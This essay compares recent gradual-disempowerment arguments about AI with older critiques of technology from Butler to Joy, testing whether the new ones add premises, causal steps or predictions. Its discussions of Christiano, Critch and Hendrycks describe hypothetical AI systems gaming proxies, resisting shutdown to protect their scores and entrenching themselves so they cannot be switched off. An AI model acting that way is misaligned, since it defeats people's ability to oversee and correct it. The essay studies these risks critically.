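# What Gradual Disempowerment Arguments Add to Older Critiques of Technology

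## The two bodies of writing and how to tell a new mechanism from an old one

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) systems replace people in them. The term dates from a January 2025 paper, though the worry appears in writing on AI risk from 2019 on. In a more familiar scenario from that writing, one powerful system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the gradual scenario, firms, governments and private people hand over one task after another, usually for a sensible reason, until people can no longer control the result.

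Writers have made similar arguments since at least the 1860s, warning that people were coming to depend on machines they could neither stop nor direct. The "older critiques" are the warnings from before about 2000, which run from a Victorian newspaper letter to a magazine essay by a software engineer.

Whether the recent arguments add anything to the older critiques affects how much weight they deserve, as well as who gets credit. People ignored the older critiques, built the machines, and on most measures grew richer. If the AI arguments only apply the same critiques to a new technology, a reader may reasonably dismiss them too. But if they identify a cause that was missing before, the fact that earlier warnings mostly weren't borne out is much weaker evidence against them.

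### From Butler to Joy

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would succeed humans and keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that fought a civil war over this prospect and then wrecked its machinery. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *La Technique* (1954, English translation 1964) that "technique", the sum of efficient methods in every field of life, had begun to follow its own laws. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines able to learn might act faster than their makers could understand them. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) classified and examined the many versions of the belief that technology has slipped out of human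 control.

In 1995 *The Washington Post* printed the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who had killed three people with bombs. Kaczynski argued, among other things, that people could slide into relying on machines until they had no practical way to overrule them. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted that passage at length in his 2000 *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and asked researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work.

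These writers form something close to a tradition, because the later ones read the earlier ones. Wiener mentioned Butler by name and defended his predictions. Winner took his central notion most directly from Ellul. The startup founder Evan Zimmerman (2026), writing in *Palladium Magazine*, calls Kaczynski Ellul's most famous intellectual descendant, and Joy quoted a passage by Kaczynski.

### The arguments since 2019

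The recent arguments also have predecessors. In the post *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a society that loses its way because machine learning is so good at pursuing whatever people can measure. In 2021, Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, focused instead on competition among many automated companies. In a 2023 version by Critch and Stuart Russell, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), these companies come to deal mainly with one another and end up with no commercial reason to protect human well-being. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies, cultures and states have served people largely because they needed people, and that AI removes that need.

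*AI agent* and *mechanism* have narrower meanings in this literature than in ordinary speech. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. For example, an agent would run a company's purchasing, while an ordinary chatbot would answer the purchasing manager's questions. A mechanism is a stated chain of causes leading from some condition, such as cheap machine labour, to some outcome, such as loss of control, and a warning can be correct without including one.

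*Alignment* is the degree to which a system does what the people it serves want. Most AI researchers apply the word to a single AI system and its designers' intentions. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues extend it to whole institutions, adding that they do not mean that institutions satisfy people completely or are just. This lets them describe a state or an economy that drifts away from what its citizens want even though every AI system inside it follows its instructions correctly. They conclude that aligning individual AI systems cannot be enough.

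### What the two literatures share

Both bodies of writing describe a change that comes in small steps. Butler wrote in The Press that the machines were gaining ground "day by day". Christiano thinks there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone off the rails, partly because many of them really will be getting richer for a while. The argument Kulveit and colleagues make doesn't depend on a sudden jump in what AI can do. Christiano does allow for an abrupt ending after a long period of gradual change. The later part of his post describes a cascade of failures among automated systems, perhaps set off by a war or a cyberattack, after which people could not recover their position.

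Nobody has to intend the outcome, either. Butler's engineers improve their machines because it pays them to. Winner quotes the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who observed that once some nations had grown strong through technical science, others with no inclination towards it had to take it up. Heisenberg compared the process to a biological one beyond human control. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect individuals and institutions to bring about the loss by following their local incentives, without the AI systems scheming. Christiano is again a partial exception, since he also worries about influence-seeking, which is behaviour that tends to increase a system's own power. Such systems might well act with something like a purpose, but no person would have planned for them to have it.

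An old objection to describing technology as out of control is still strong. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American arms economy whom Winner also quotes, wrote that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that the image of a runaway weapons system distracts people from the officials who order the weapons. Winner thought such criticisms made a great deal of sense and admitted that his own approach was one-sided. The same dispute has returned with AI. Kulveit and colleagues remark that economists mostly worry about AI concentrating power in a small group of people, and they add that power might also pass to the AI systems, at the expense of people generally. If Melman's point holds for AI, the outcome to fear is a few people in charge, and "humanity loses control" misdescribes it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to show that power could pass to the AI systems themselves, rather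 than to the people who control them.

Dependence on machines, on both accounts, becomes hard to reverse. Butler proposed, with a straight face, the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, the servitude had already begun. Christiano's reason is different: some states may put on the brakes, but they will then fall behind others economically and militarily. Kulveit and colleagues use the phrase "effectively irreversible" and point out that countries which forgo AI to protect their citizens' influence may end up with the smaller economies. Being unable to live without machines and being unable to afford restraint while rivals show none are separate causes. A treaty might deal with the rivals. It would do nothing for people who had forgotten how to manage by themselves. (The contrast with Butler is less neat than the 1863 letter suggests, because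 by *Erewhon* he had added that whoever neglects machinery falls behind in competition.)

The remaining shared claim concerns the loss of understanding, and the older authors differ on it. Butler did not make this claim in his letter, where he imagined the machines' human attendants as physicians "thoroughly acquainted with their constitutions". The claim is central for Wiener, who argued that automatic programming leaves designers and operators without an effective grasp of how the machine reaches its conclusions. He thought people might work it out eventually, but that criticism is useless once the machine has finished, just as a driver's reaction is useless once the car has hit the wall.

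Winner thought the difficulty was one of language. He wrote that the concepts engineers use to build and maintain a technology are the wrong ones for understanding what it does to a community, and that the public has no other concepts to use.

Christiano's version is closer to Wiener's. In it, people keep repairing the flawed measures their machines pursue until the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, and then they hand that work to machines too. Kulveit and colleagues imagine laws that citizens cannot follow without AI assistance and financial markets too fast for people to take part in.

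At a very general level, a reader could match the two literatures claim by claim and find little new. But "change is gradual and hard to undo" is true of many things, including the spread of writing and the growth of cities. We can't tell from that claim alone what drives the change or why it should end badly.

### What the recent authors say about their own novelty

Christiano writes near the top of his post that "none of the concerns in this post are novel," though he does not name the people who raised them first. He also concedes that in the short term the forces he describes look much like corporate lobbying, or like the ordinary difficulty of getting an agent to serve the person who hired him. He says he wants to give a more realistic picture of failure than the stereotype of a sudden takeover, a modest aim that he could achieve by restating older concerns.

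Kulveit and colleagues call AI a unique disruptor of the economy, culture and the state. They write that it could disrupt the link between work, income and consumption "in a way that no previous technology has", since earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic. They also argue that people still had to make and pass on ideas when using the printing press and the video camera, whereas AI could take over all the human thinking involved.

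*Gradual Disempowerment* describes its argument as a generalisation of earlier work that looked at the economy or culture in isolation. It credits the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, writing in 2018, with the idea that AI may replace workers, whereas older technology moved them into other jobs. It says that one of the risks in Critch and Russell's 2023 list matches its own, and it traces the idea of a slow decline to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By this account, most parts of the argument had been in print for some years, and the paper's contribution was to join them and show how trouble in one institution spreads to the rest.

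The paper's January 2025 version cites none of the six older authors, though it does cite other older books. These include Charles Tilly's 1990 history of European states, a 1987 volume on Arab governments that depend on oil revenue, and Marshall McLuhan's *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962), which Kulveit and colleagues cite only for the point that printing changed how culture spreads. Winner had named McLuhan and Ellul as the two writers who made modern audiences notice the technology around them, so the paper cites a writer close to the older tradition but does not draw on the tradition itself.

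"Gradual Disempowerment" comes closest to the tradition's central problem when it draws on a 2015 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe about technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. Kulveit and colleagues take from the article the idea that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes, even though each person or firm can make uncompetitive choices for a time.

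The missing names are weak evidence about whether the mechanism is new, because people can reinvent an argument without having heard of it, and they can also cite Ellul throughout and still say something he never thought of. But the omission does mean that Kulveit and colleagues have not compared their mechanism with the older ones. Their claim that AI is unique rests on a comparison with earlier technologies, not with earlier arguments.

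Zimmerman argues that people are wrong to present their fears of AI as unprecedented. His evidence goes back well past Butler, to Icarus, the Golem of Prague and the Greek smith-god Hephaestus. These examples show that the fear is old, but not that its causes have stayed the same. The Golem runs amok, so its story is, if anything, an ancestor of the sudden takeover. Neither it nor the story of Icarus explains why a society of sensible people would hand over its affairs piece by piece.

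Winner complained in 1977 that one observer after another "discovers" technology and announces it to the world as something new. He was not writing about AI, but his remark is a fair caution for anyone who sees the word "unprecedented" in a paper about it.

### Three questions

A comparison that avoids both habits has to look at mechanisms, and it can do so by putting three questions to each recent argument.

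1. Does it add a premise, that is, a statement about the world that the older argument did without or denied?
2. Does it add a causal step between the starting condition and the outcome?
3. Does it yield a different prediction, or a different remedy?

On the first question, about premises, Butler differs from Kulveit and colleagues. Writing in The Press, Butler assumed that machines would need people to build, feed and repair them for as far ahead as he could see. He took comfort in this because he thought machines that depended on us would treat us kindly. In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will be able to replace people in almost every social function. These premises lead to different predictions. Butler expected humans to live on as well-kept domestic animals, while Kulveit and colleagues think people may be unable to afford food or land.

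A causal step explains how a cause leads to an outcome. Suppose two writers agree that machines will do most of the work and that citizens will lose their say in government, but only one adds that a government funded by taxes from machines has less reason to listen to voters. That added claim is a causal step. It makes a vague warning specific enough that readers could find it wrong, for instance by checking it against countries that live on oil revenue.

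Predictions and remedies are the most demanding part of the test. New vocabulary can make almost any restatement look like an advance, but it does not change what people should expect or do. If a recent argument leads to the same forecast as Ellul's and the same advice as Butler's, its additional premises add nothing. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of national output that AI systems produce, which at least gives people something specific to observe.

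One weakness of the test is that the older texts are often loose enough for a generous reader to find anything in them. Butler's letter is half a joke. Winner's book is largely about other people's beliefs, and he called the notion of autonomous technology, at least on its surface, "patently bizarre". The fairest rule is probably to credit an author with a premise or a step only where he states it, not where his sentences are merely compatible with it. This will sometimes give the older authors too little credit, but a looser rule would use hindsight to credit them with arguments they did not make.

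The three questions alone do not distinguish a claim that nobody had made in print before from an old claim whose conditions are only now being met.

Wiener supplies an example of the latter. Butler had predicted in 1863 that machines would come to dominate mankind once people had given them a self-regulating power that would serve them as intellect serves us. Wiener reported in 1960 that many people had flatly contradicted this, arguing that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He granted that the machines of Butler's day were "far less hazardous" than those of his own, because they involved only power and no degree of thinking or communication. But by 1960, he wrote, some checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. The predicted outcome was the same as in 1863, but a condition that Butler had only imagined had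 begun to hold.

Wiener thought the human brain was still far superior in the higher areas of logic, and expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time. An old claim can thus become more pressing gradually, with no date on which it becomes a new one. An old argument whose conditions now hold is more useful to someone deciding what to do about AI than an original one whose conditions do not.

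Kulveit and colleagues write that AI can disrupt the economy as no earlier technology could. This is a claim about conditions, as Wiener's was. We will learn whether it is true from evidence about what AI systems can do and how firms use them. But to learn whether the reasoning from those conditions to a loss of human control is new, we have to go back to the texts.

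## Christiano's 2019 scenario: pursuing what can be measured

Part I of Christiano's post, which he sums up as "going out with a whimper", begins with an example about persuasion. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and use it to find what will persuade him. Either way, she soon learns whether she succeeded. If she instead wants to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, she can't quickly measure how well she is doing, so trial and error won't work. She has to understand what she is doing and why it should turn out well.

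*What failure looks like* lists several more pairs of this kind. Police can reduce the number of reported crimes or prevent crime. An adviser can increase a client's wealth on paper or the client's actual control over resources. The first item in each pair is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Institutions already favor proxies because they are easier to pursue. Christiano argues that machine learning strengthens this tendency because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and keep whichever scores best, but helps much less with goals that nobody can score.

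He then describes how four proxies stop tracking what they were meant to measure. Companies pursue profit as a measure of what they give consumers, and end up mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors who want to affect the world end up surrounded by advisers who falsely persuade them that they have. Police forces come to reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating the people who complain. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and the laws come to keep up that appearance by weakening the public's ability to perceive problems at all. Christiano expects the proxies to serve people reasonably well at first, and he uses the word "eventually" in describing each failure.

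For a while people also keep the proxies useful by improving measures and banning abuses one at a time. Once they automate these repairs too, the system making them needs a measurable objective of its own. It may look further ahead than the systems it corrects, but it still pursues a proxy. By then any large reform also has to overcome millions of systems whose scores it would lower.

The system is good at making society look prosperous, which is another reason nobody recognises a moment of failure. A citizen who suspects that something has gone wrong would normally check the statistics, but these look excellent. Christiano expects populist movements that vaguely sense trouble but have no clear idea of what to change. In the end, human values are one of many forces shaping the future, and not an especially strong one.

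### Why more search is not enough

A small calculation shows that when machines search harder, proxies do not obviously diverge from what they are meant to measure. Suppose a minister must choose among several policies and can see only a score for each, equal to the policy's true value plus an error. Values and errors are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The minister picks the policy with the highest score.

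Value and error enter the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. With 10 policies, the highest score averages about 2.18, so the chosen policy has an expected true value of about 1.09 and its score overstates that value by about 1.09 on average. With 1,000 policies, the highest score averages about 4.58, and the expected true value and average overstatement are each about 2.29.

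Searching 1,000 policies instead of 10 widens the gap between the chosen policy's score and its true value, but it also more than doubles the true value. A minister who could see true values directly would do better still, getting about 1.54 from 10 policies and 3.24 from 1,000, but one who relies on scores never loses by searching further. If the errors in real measures behaved like this, machine learning would make official figures less trustworthy while improving people's lives. The scenario therefore needs a further assumption, and there are two obvious candidates.

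One is that the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve. If the normal errors are replaced with errors from a Cauchy distribution, a standard example, and the true values stay the same, the top-scoring of 10 policies has an expected true value of about 0.41. The top-scoring of 1,000 has an expected true value below 0.01, so the minister might as well have picked at random. The highest score among 1,000 is typically in the hundreds, while a true value drawn from a bell curve almost never exceeds four. A score that high is nearly all error, so a wide search tends to select the policy that the measure overrates most.

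The result depends on the errors having heavier tails than the values. If a few policies are also far better than the rest, a very high score is again evidence of a very good policy, and when errors and values have the same distribution, half of the score on average reflects the policy's actual value. Which case holds will differ between fields such as drug discovery and policing, and Christiano offers no evidence on this.

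The other assumption is that some strategies act on the measure itself. Imagine a police department that has 100 hours to spend and cares only about lowering the number of reported crimes. An hour of patrol prevents one crime and so lowers the total by one. An hour spent talking victims out of filing reports prevents no crime. If it removes only half a report on average, the department will spend every hour on patrol, which also prevents the most crime. If someone finds a way to remove two reports an hour, the department will spend every hour on that instead, and the number of crimes it prevents will fall from 100 to zero. In this case the department produces the error in the measure, and a better search for strategies makes it more likely that someone will discover how to do so.

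This version fits Christiano's post better. Hiding failures, suppressing complaints and flattering the people being advised are all ways of influencing a measure. The sudden switch from patrolling to suppressing complaints explains why a proxy might work for years before it fails.

It also has a real precedent. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, discusses CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and whose figures affect officers' pay and promotion. By Clarke's account, it made cities much safer at first but later led to widespread misreporting. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke thinks the pressure to meet the figures may have left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, but he is tentative because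 departments introduced other successful measures at the same time. CompStat supports the claim that people will corrupt a measure when their careers depend on it, but it is weaker support for the rest of the scenario because outsiders discovered the misreporting.

### Winner's "reverse adaptation"

Police managers didn't need machine learning to do any of this. Winner had described a related process in 1977, which he called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He thought that in large technical systems people often come to want what their tools can deliver, whereas on the usual view they first decide what they want and then look for a tool.

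One of Winner's examples concerns measurement directly. American universities relied on the College Entrance Examination Board's tests, in which students spent four hours making pencil marks that a computer then scored. Students and teachers soon understood the stakes, and many final-year pupils spent most of their time practising what was likely to be tested. The tests could measure only what multiple-choice answers can record, which excluded writing, and by the time Winner wrote there was real concern that elementary writing skills were deteriorating. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would stop valuing writing unless the Board tested it.

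Much of Christiano's list also appears in Winner. Winner describes regulatory commissions dominated by the industries they regulate, and power companies that spend millions advertising luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis. By "system" he means a large organisation of people who act and think. He hypothesises that these patterns become more important as large systems take over more of social life, but he doesn't claim they are universal.

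The two arguments differ on what happens to people's aims. In Christiano's scenario, citizens still want safety, and the police give them a false impression of it. In principle, someone could discover the gap between impression and reality by counting crimes. In the College Board case, there may be no such gap left to discover, because teachers who have stopped valuing writing will not be disappointed by the test. Winner says that such needs are real, not false, but that they are not autonomous, because the system that satisfies them also helped to create them. His account is in one respect more troubling than Christiano's, because better measurement would not help. Christiano comes close to it only when he says that legislation may undermine people's ability to perceive problems.

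Winner and Christiano also give different causes. Winner's systems control markets, voters and customers because systems that are large, expensive and interdependent cannot tolerate surprises. Christiano's argument, unlike Winner's, relies on a search through a vast number of strategies. He therefore has a reason to expect the problem to grow with computing power, even in a small firm that doesn't depend on others.

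Ellul partly anticipated the automated repair of proxies in a passage that Winner quotes. He claims that people no longer really choose between techniques, because they can only pick the most efficient one, and that a machine could do the same. Ellul says this to belittle a choice that people still make. Christiano supposes that a machine actually makes it, and that people could not take the job back because they no longer understand it. If authors are credited strictly with what they state, that step is Christiano's.

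The outcome Christiano describes has a closer precedent in Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks than in Ellul or Winner. Bostrom sorted these risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a whimper, civilisation survives and even flourishes technically, but it develops gradually and irrevocably in a direction that leaves little or nothing of what we value. Bostrom's main example was evolutionary, with competition slowly eroding human values, whereas Christiano attributed the whimper to the pursuit of what can be measured, which readers could already see in a police department.

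### More than a bad bureaucracy?

Soon after the post appeared, the economist Robin Hanson argued in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano had described an ordinary agency problem and then assumed, without support from the economics literature, that it would become catastrophic. In economics, an agent is anyone whom a "principal" pays to act for them, and economists have studied for decades how agents exploit what their principals cannot see. Hanson argued that if we do twice as much through agents, we should expect both our losses to them and our gains to about double. He also argued that economists do not find cleverer agents to be worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the predicted losses are typically modest. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch looking for someone to manage the kingdom, where it is far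 from obvious that the child does worse by hiring from a more capable pool.

The objection works well against anyone who thinks intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous to its employer, but it is weaker evidence that the losses will stay small. Most of these models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that someone will enforce the contract. They don't cover a monarch who has never heard of embezzlement and whose steward appoints the judges, which is roughly the position of the people in Christiano's scenario.

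Christiano replied that he expected losses to AI agents to be ordinary in size, not unusually large, but that together these systems would become rich and influential. Humans would still be better off in absolute terms unless conflict followed, much as Americans gain from a richer China. But they would lose their share of influence over the future, which makes this a relative disempowerment. The literature Hanson relied on barely covers it, because economists study how much an agent can extract from a principal and seldom what a whole class of agents later does with the money.

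The reply makes the scenario easier to believe but doesn't fit the text well, because extortion, theft and intimidation by the police sound like absolute losses. Clarke noticed the confusion and listed four worlds that readers might have in mind. In the worst, humans slowly die out, as insects do in ours. In another, people are free of disease and ageing but spend their lives in addictive virtual realities. In the remaining two, life is better than today, but humanity realizes only part of its potential. Clarke thought Christiano meant one of these better worlds, but could not see why it was the most likely. He offered academic publishing as a mild precedent. The pressure to publish does some harm, yet important research continues, and it isn't obvious what would work better.

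Since the industrial revolution, people have used more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has mostly improved. This seems to favour the optimists, but throughout that period people were also the ones correcting the proxies' failures. Christiano answers such comparisons by arguing that human reasoning has so far been practically the only thing steering the future, and that AI introduces a competitor. If so, past success at correction is little evidence of what will happen once people can no longer follow the corrections. Given that record, though, Christiano needs to show that people will reach that point, and in the post he asserts this more than he argues for it.

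Another objection is that Part I seems incoherent if its AIs are narrow systems. Many readers took it that way, with each system trained on one crude metric and the scheming agents appearing only in Part II. A program that only minimises complaints could hardly plan a months-long campaign of intimidation and outwit the journalists investigating it. If it were general enough to do that, people could presumably teach it a subtler goal.

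Christiano answered that he had said nothing about narrowness or agency. The systems in Part I are neither narrow nor non-agentic, and they may have a detailed understanding of the world. Humans do the trial and error, trying out systems and keeping the ones that score well, because we don't understand the systems well enough to choose on any other basis. A system that understands what Bob wants may still be selected for its score on a measure of it.

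This answers the first half of the objection. The second half depends on an empirical question about training. People can test an AI system only on tasks with fairly quick results, but they will then use it on tasks that take years. On those longer tasks, the system might apply a sensible understanding of what people wanted, or it might keep pursuing good scores and plan further ahead to get them. Christiano considered it an open question which would happen. He said that Part I describes what happens if efforts to get the first outcome fail.

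The clarification also makes Part I less like the older critiques than it first appears. Bureaucracies and markets pursue crude measures partly because they are clumsy, but their clumsiness also protects people by making cheating easier to catch. Christiano's systems pursue crude measures with great skill, which removes that protection.

### What would make the loss permanent

CompStat was a failure that people could discover and correct. Clarke thought Christiano had not explained why the failure in his scenario would be different, and suggested five mechanisms. He expected three of them mostly to delay a remedy: individual firms and governments lose out if they give up useful AI alone, people who profit from it lobby against regulation, and people honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. In that disagreement, those who think nothing is wrong have all the good statistics, while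 their critics have only a feeling that the world could be better.

Clarke relies on the other two, dependency and opposition, to explain permanence rather than just delay. He illustrates dependency by imagining that research showed using electricity would eventually make our future worse. People would look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would switch off the power. People would also lose skills. Once AI systems do most medical and legal work, there would be little reason to keep paying for medical and law schools, and after a generation nobody would be left who could take over.

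Opposition comes from the AI systems themselves, because switching them off would lower their scores. How serious this is depends on what they can do. An automated police service that tries to minimise each day's complaints might protect people better if they don't complain, and Clarke does not expect it to do much worse than that. A more general system could divide its opponents, or cut funding for research into AI that pursues hard-to-measure goals.

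Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade land for guns, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Early trade did make Māori better off, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the British were established, they broke agreements and turned to confiscation and war, and by 1872 they had a large say in the country's future. Clarke's example of dependency is farming. It arguably made life worse for thousands of years, but people could not go back because there were too many of them to feed by hunting and gathering.

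Clarke calls these cases "far from decisive", and he picked them because they fit. He left it to future work to look for cases in which people recovered despite the same pressures. In a comment on Clarke's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah found the New Zealand parallel surprisingly good and said that dependency and opposition were his main reasons for expecting the loss to last.

Neither dependency nor opposition is specific to Part I, however. Dependency is the oldest idea in this literature. Butler made the same point as Clarke's electricity example in the Victorian era, when he remarked that people who cannot bring themselves to destroy their machines are already in servitude. The argument may well be stronger now, if AI can replace doctors as well as their instruments, but the reasoning is the same. Opposition would make the loss permanent only if AI systems resisted correction over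 long periods. The British in New Zealand could do this because they had their own aims and kept pursuing them when those aims no longer suited the Māori. An AI system trained on a proxy might behave similarly, but that depends on what goals such systems acquire, and Part I was meant to work without settling that question.

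## Competition among AI-run firms and agents

Even if every AI system did what its owner asked and never resisted correction, a company that wanted to put people back in charge of its decisions might be unable to do so, because faster rivals would take its customers. Andrew Critch explored this possibility in his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" describes a world with many AI-enabled powers instead of one. In the post's stories, humanity dies out without any single person or machine being the cause.

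### The production web

The main story begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. The managers soon find that it can do almost their whole job, including directing their staff. Companies that use it outperform their competitors, so the competitors adopt it too. One company then develops a similar assistant for engineers, which can also upgrade the management software.

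Critch later retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). *TASRA* describes a change that is pleasant at first, with generous severance packages, falling prices and a better quality of life in almost every country. Some companies keep human workers on principle, but they can't match their rivals' prices and eventually automate or close. Meanwhile, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight trade more and more with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside input.

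The harm comes later and builds slowly. Auditors learn little because the companies leave no records that people can follow. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the 2021 post, people die out. In the 2023 version, the best case is a coordinated shutdown, followed by decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

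Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spreads during a period when it benefits the people who use it.
2. Competition moves control from people to AI systems, because companies work faster when they automate and close deals faster when their partners are automated too.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down, or by how much.
4. Once the loop has closed, the companies inside it have no commercial reason to protect human well-being.

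Critch doesn't want readers to depend on the details of his story, so he retells it with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and with the process starting from a digital currency and taking a couple of years. He calls the common pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone may lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to keep one person away from it. Critch suspects that correcting or closing one AI company could likewise be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete, and would not be enough anyway.

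The competition argument explains why companies would automate, but it explains less well why they would become dangerous. A company with no reason to protect people doesn't necessarily have a reason to harm them. Critch and Russell suggest the harm would be a side effect. They compare the web of automated companies to algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes produce toxins that poison swimmers. But governments can often stop a factory that poisons people, so the story also depends on governments failing to stop these companies.

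Proponents of gradual disempowerment arguments point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to regulate or shut down. The example shows that an industry can escape control even while people own the companies, work in them and buy what they sell. It is therefore not evidence that AI-run firms would be harder to control if people no longer filled those roles.

### Who would build a closed loop?

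Critch credits the idea of a self-contained network of companies to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In his 2016 essay *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with algorithms and robots, each time to increase profit. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy would still show all the usual signs of growth, but it would no longer serve anyone's needs.

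His simplest example has two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading and expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander then gives a good argument against his own idea. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sold to people, and so on. Nobody has any use for a closed loop of companies, so nobody would pay to create one, and it could form only by accident. People should also remain the final shareholders, even if they own companies through many layers of funds.

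He accepts that if a hundred layers of business separate a mining company from any consumer, and each layer is slightly out of line with the one it serves, the mining company may end up doing something nobody wants. If each layer passed on 99% of what it received, only about 37% would survive a hundred layers, so the economy would be very wasteful but would still have customers.

The production web offers an answer, absent from Alexander's essay, to the question of who would build the loop. A purchasing system picks a supplier that replies in seconds over one that has to wait for a manager. If enough purchasing systems do this, trade shifts to automated companies dealing with each other, even though no company set out to exclude people.

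The answer is less satisfactory on shareholders. A company that trades only with machines may still pay its profits to people, who will spend them on food and houses, which gives other companies a reason to supply these. For companies to form a closed loop that leaves people out, they must keep the profits among themselves. Competition could encourage this, since a company that reinvests everything may outgrow one that pays dividends, but owners with any control would object to never being paid. The loop therefore requires that owners have already lost control of their companies. Critch describes boards that are overwhelmed, which illustrates this loss of control but doesn't really explain it. Christiano replied to him that AI assistants aligned with their owners would prevent it.

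### Selection by owners and selection by machines

A more general version of the argument treats AI systems as an evolving population. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The paper argues that AI agents will meet these conditions, none of which requires genes. Agents will vary because companies adapt them to different jobs, new versions will resemble old ones because developers reuse and imitate what works, and the more successful designs will spread.

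Almost any product meets these conditions, so the more important question is which traits spread. Hendrycks expects harmful ones to have an advantage. He compares an agent ordered never to break the law with one ordered not to get caught breaking it. The second has every option the first has, plus a few more that will sometimes be profitable. Likewise, an agent is more likely to survive if it is so entangled in a company's operations that switching it off is inconvenient.

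Hendrycks calls the resulting agents selfish, defining the word by their behaviour rather than their intentions. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies the word to an AI that leaves many people jobless, even if it has no idea what a human is. By that definition, a power loom that put weavers out of work was selfish. "Selection favours selfish AIs" then means little more than that companies will buy machines that do the work. If "selfish" means deceptive or power-seeking, the claim is more alarming but needs more evidence.

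One of his own examples suggests the opposite. Google's Chrome browser displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer after browsers had gone through many rounds of variation and imitation. Users selected Chrome for features such as tabs and a pop-up blocker, and they got a better browser.

His account of chess programs better supports his argument. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion using explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. It was stronger and could learn other games, but people could not easily see how it made its decisions. Developers accepted this in exchange for the performance. The example shows that competition can erode a safety property that developers aren't rewarded for keeping, but it doesn't show that competition produces deceit.

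Butler had already described selection by customers in his 1863 letter to The Press, where he wrote that usefulness to man had done for machines what natural selection did for plants and animals. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. This kind of selection makes machines better servants, as it did with browsers. But Butler worried that people would become servants too, as more of them spent their lives tending and improving machines.

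In *Erewhon*, Butler added competition among the owners of machines. The novel's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", argues that animals advance because they struggle with one another and the weaker ones die. Machines can't struggle, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who stops improving his machinery falls behind his competitors and may be ruined. Each owner therefore has a good reason to adopt the better machine, and together they produce a result that none of them chose. This is half of Critch and Russell's second step, and it was published 149 years before Critch's post.

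The treatise even has something like Critch's web of specialised companies, in the form of specialised machines that make one another. Its author answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover can't reproduce without bumblebees either, and nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. He adds that a complicated machine is really a city or a society, with each part made by its own kind of machine.

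In Butler's network, however, people still help machines reproduce, as bees help flowers. In his 1863 letter, Butler allowed that machines might eventually develop their own reproductive organs, because people would profit from it, but he could hardly imagine how.

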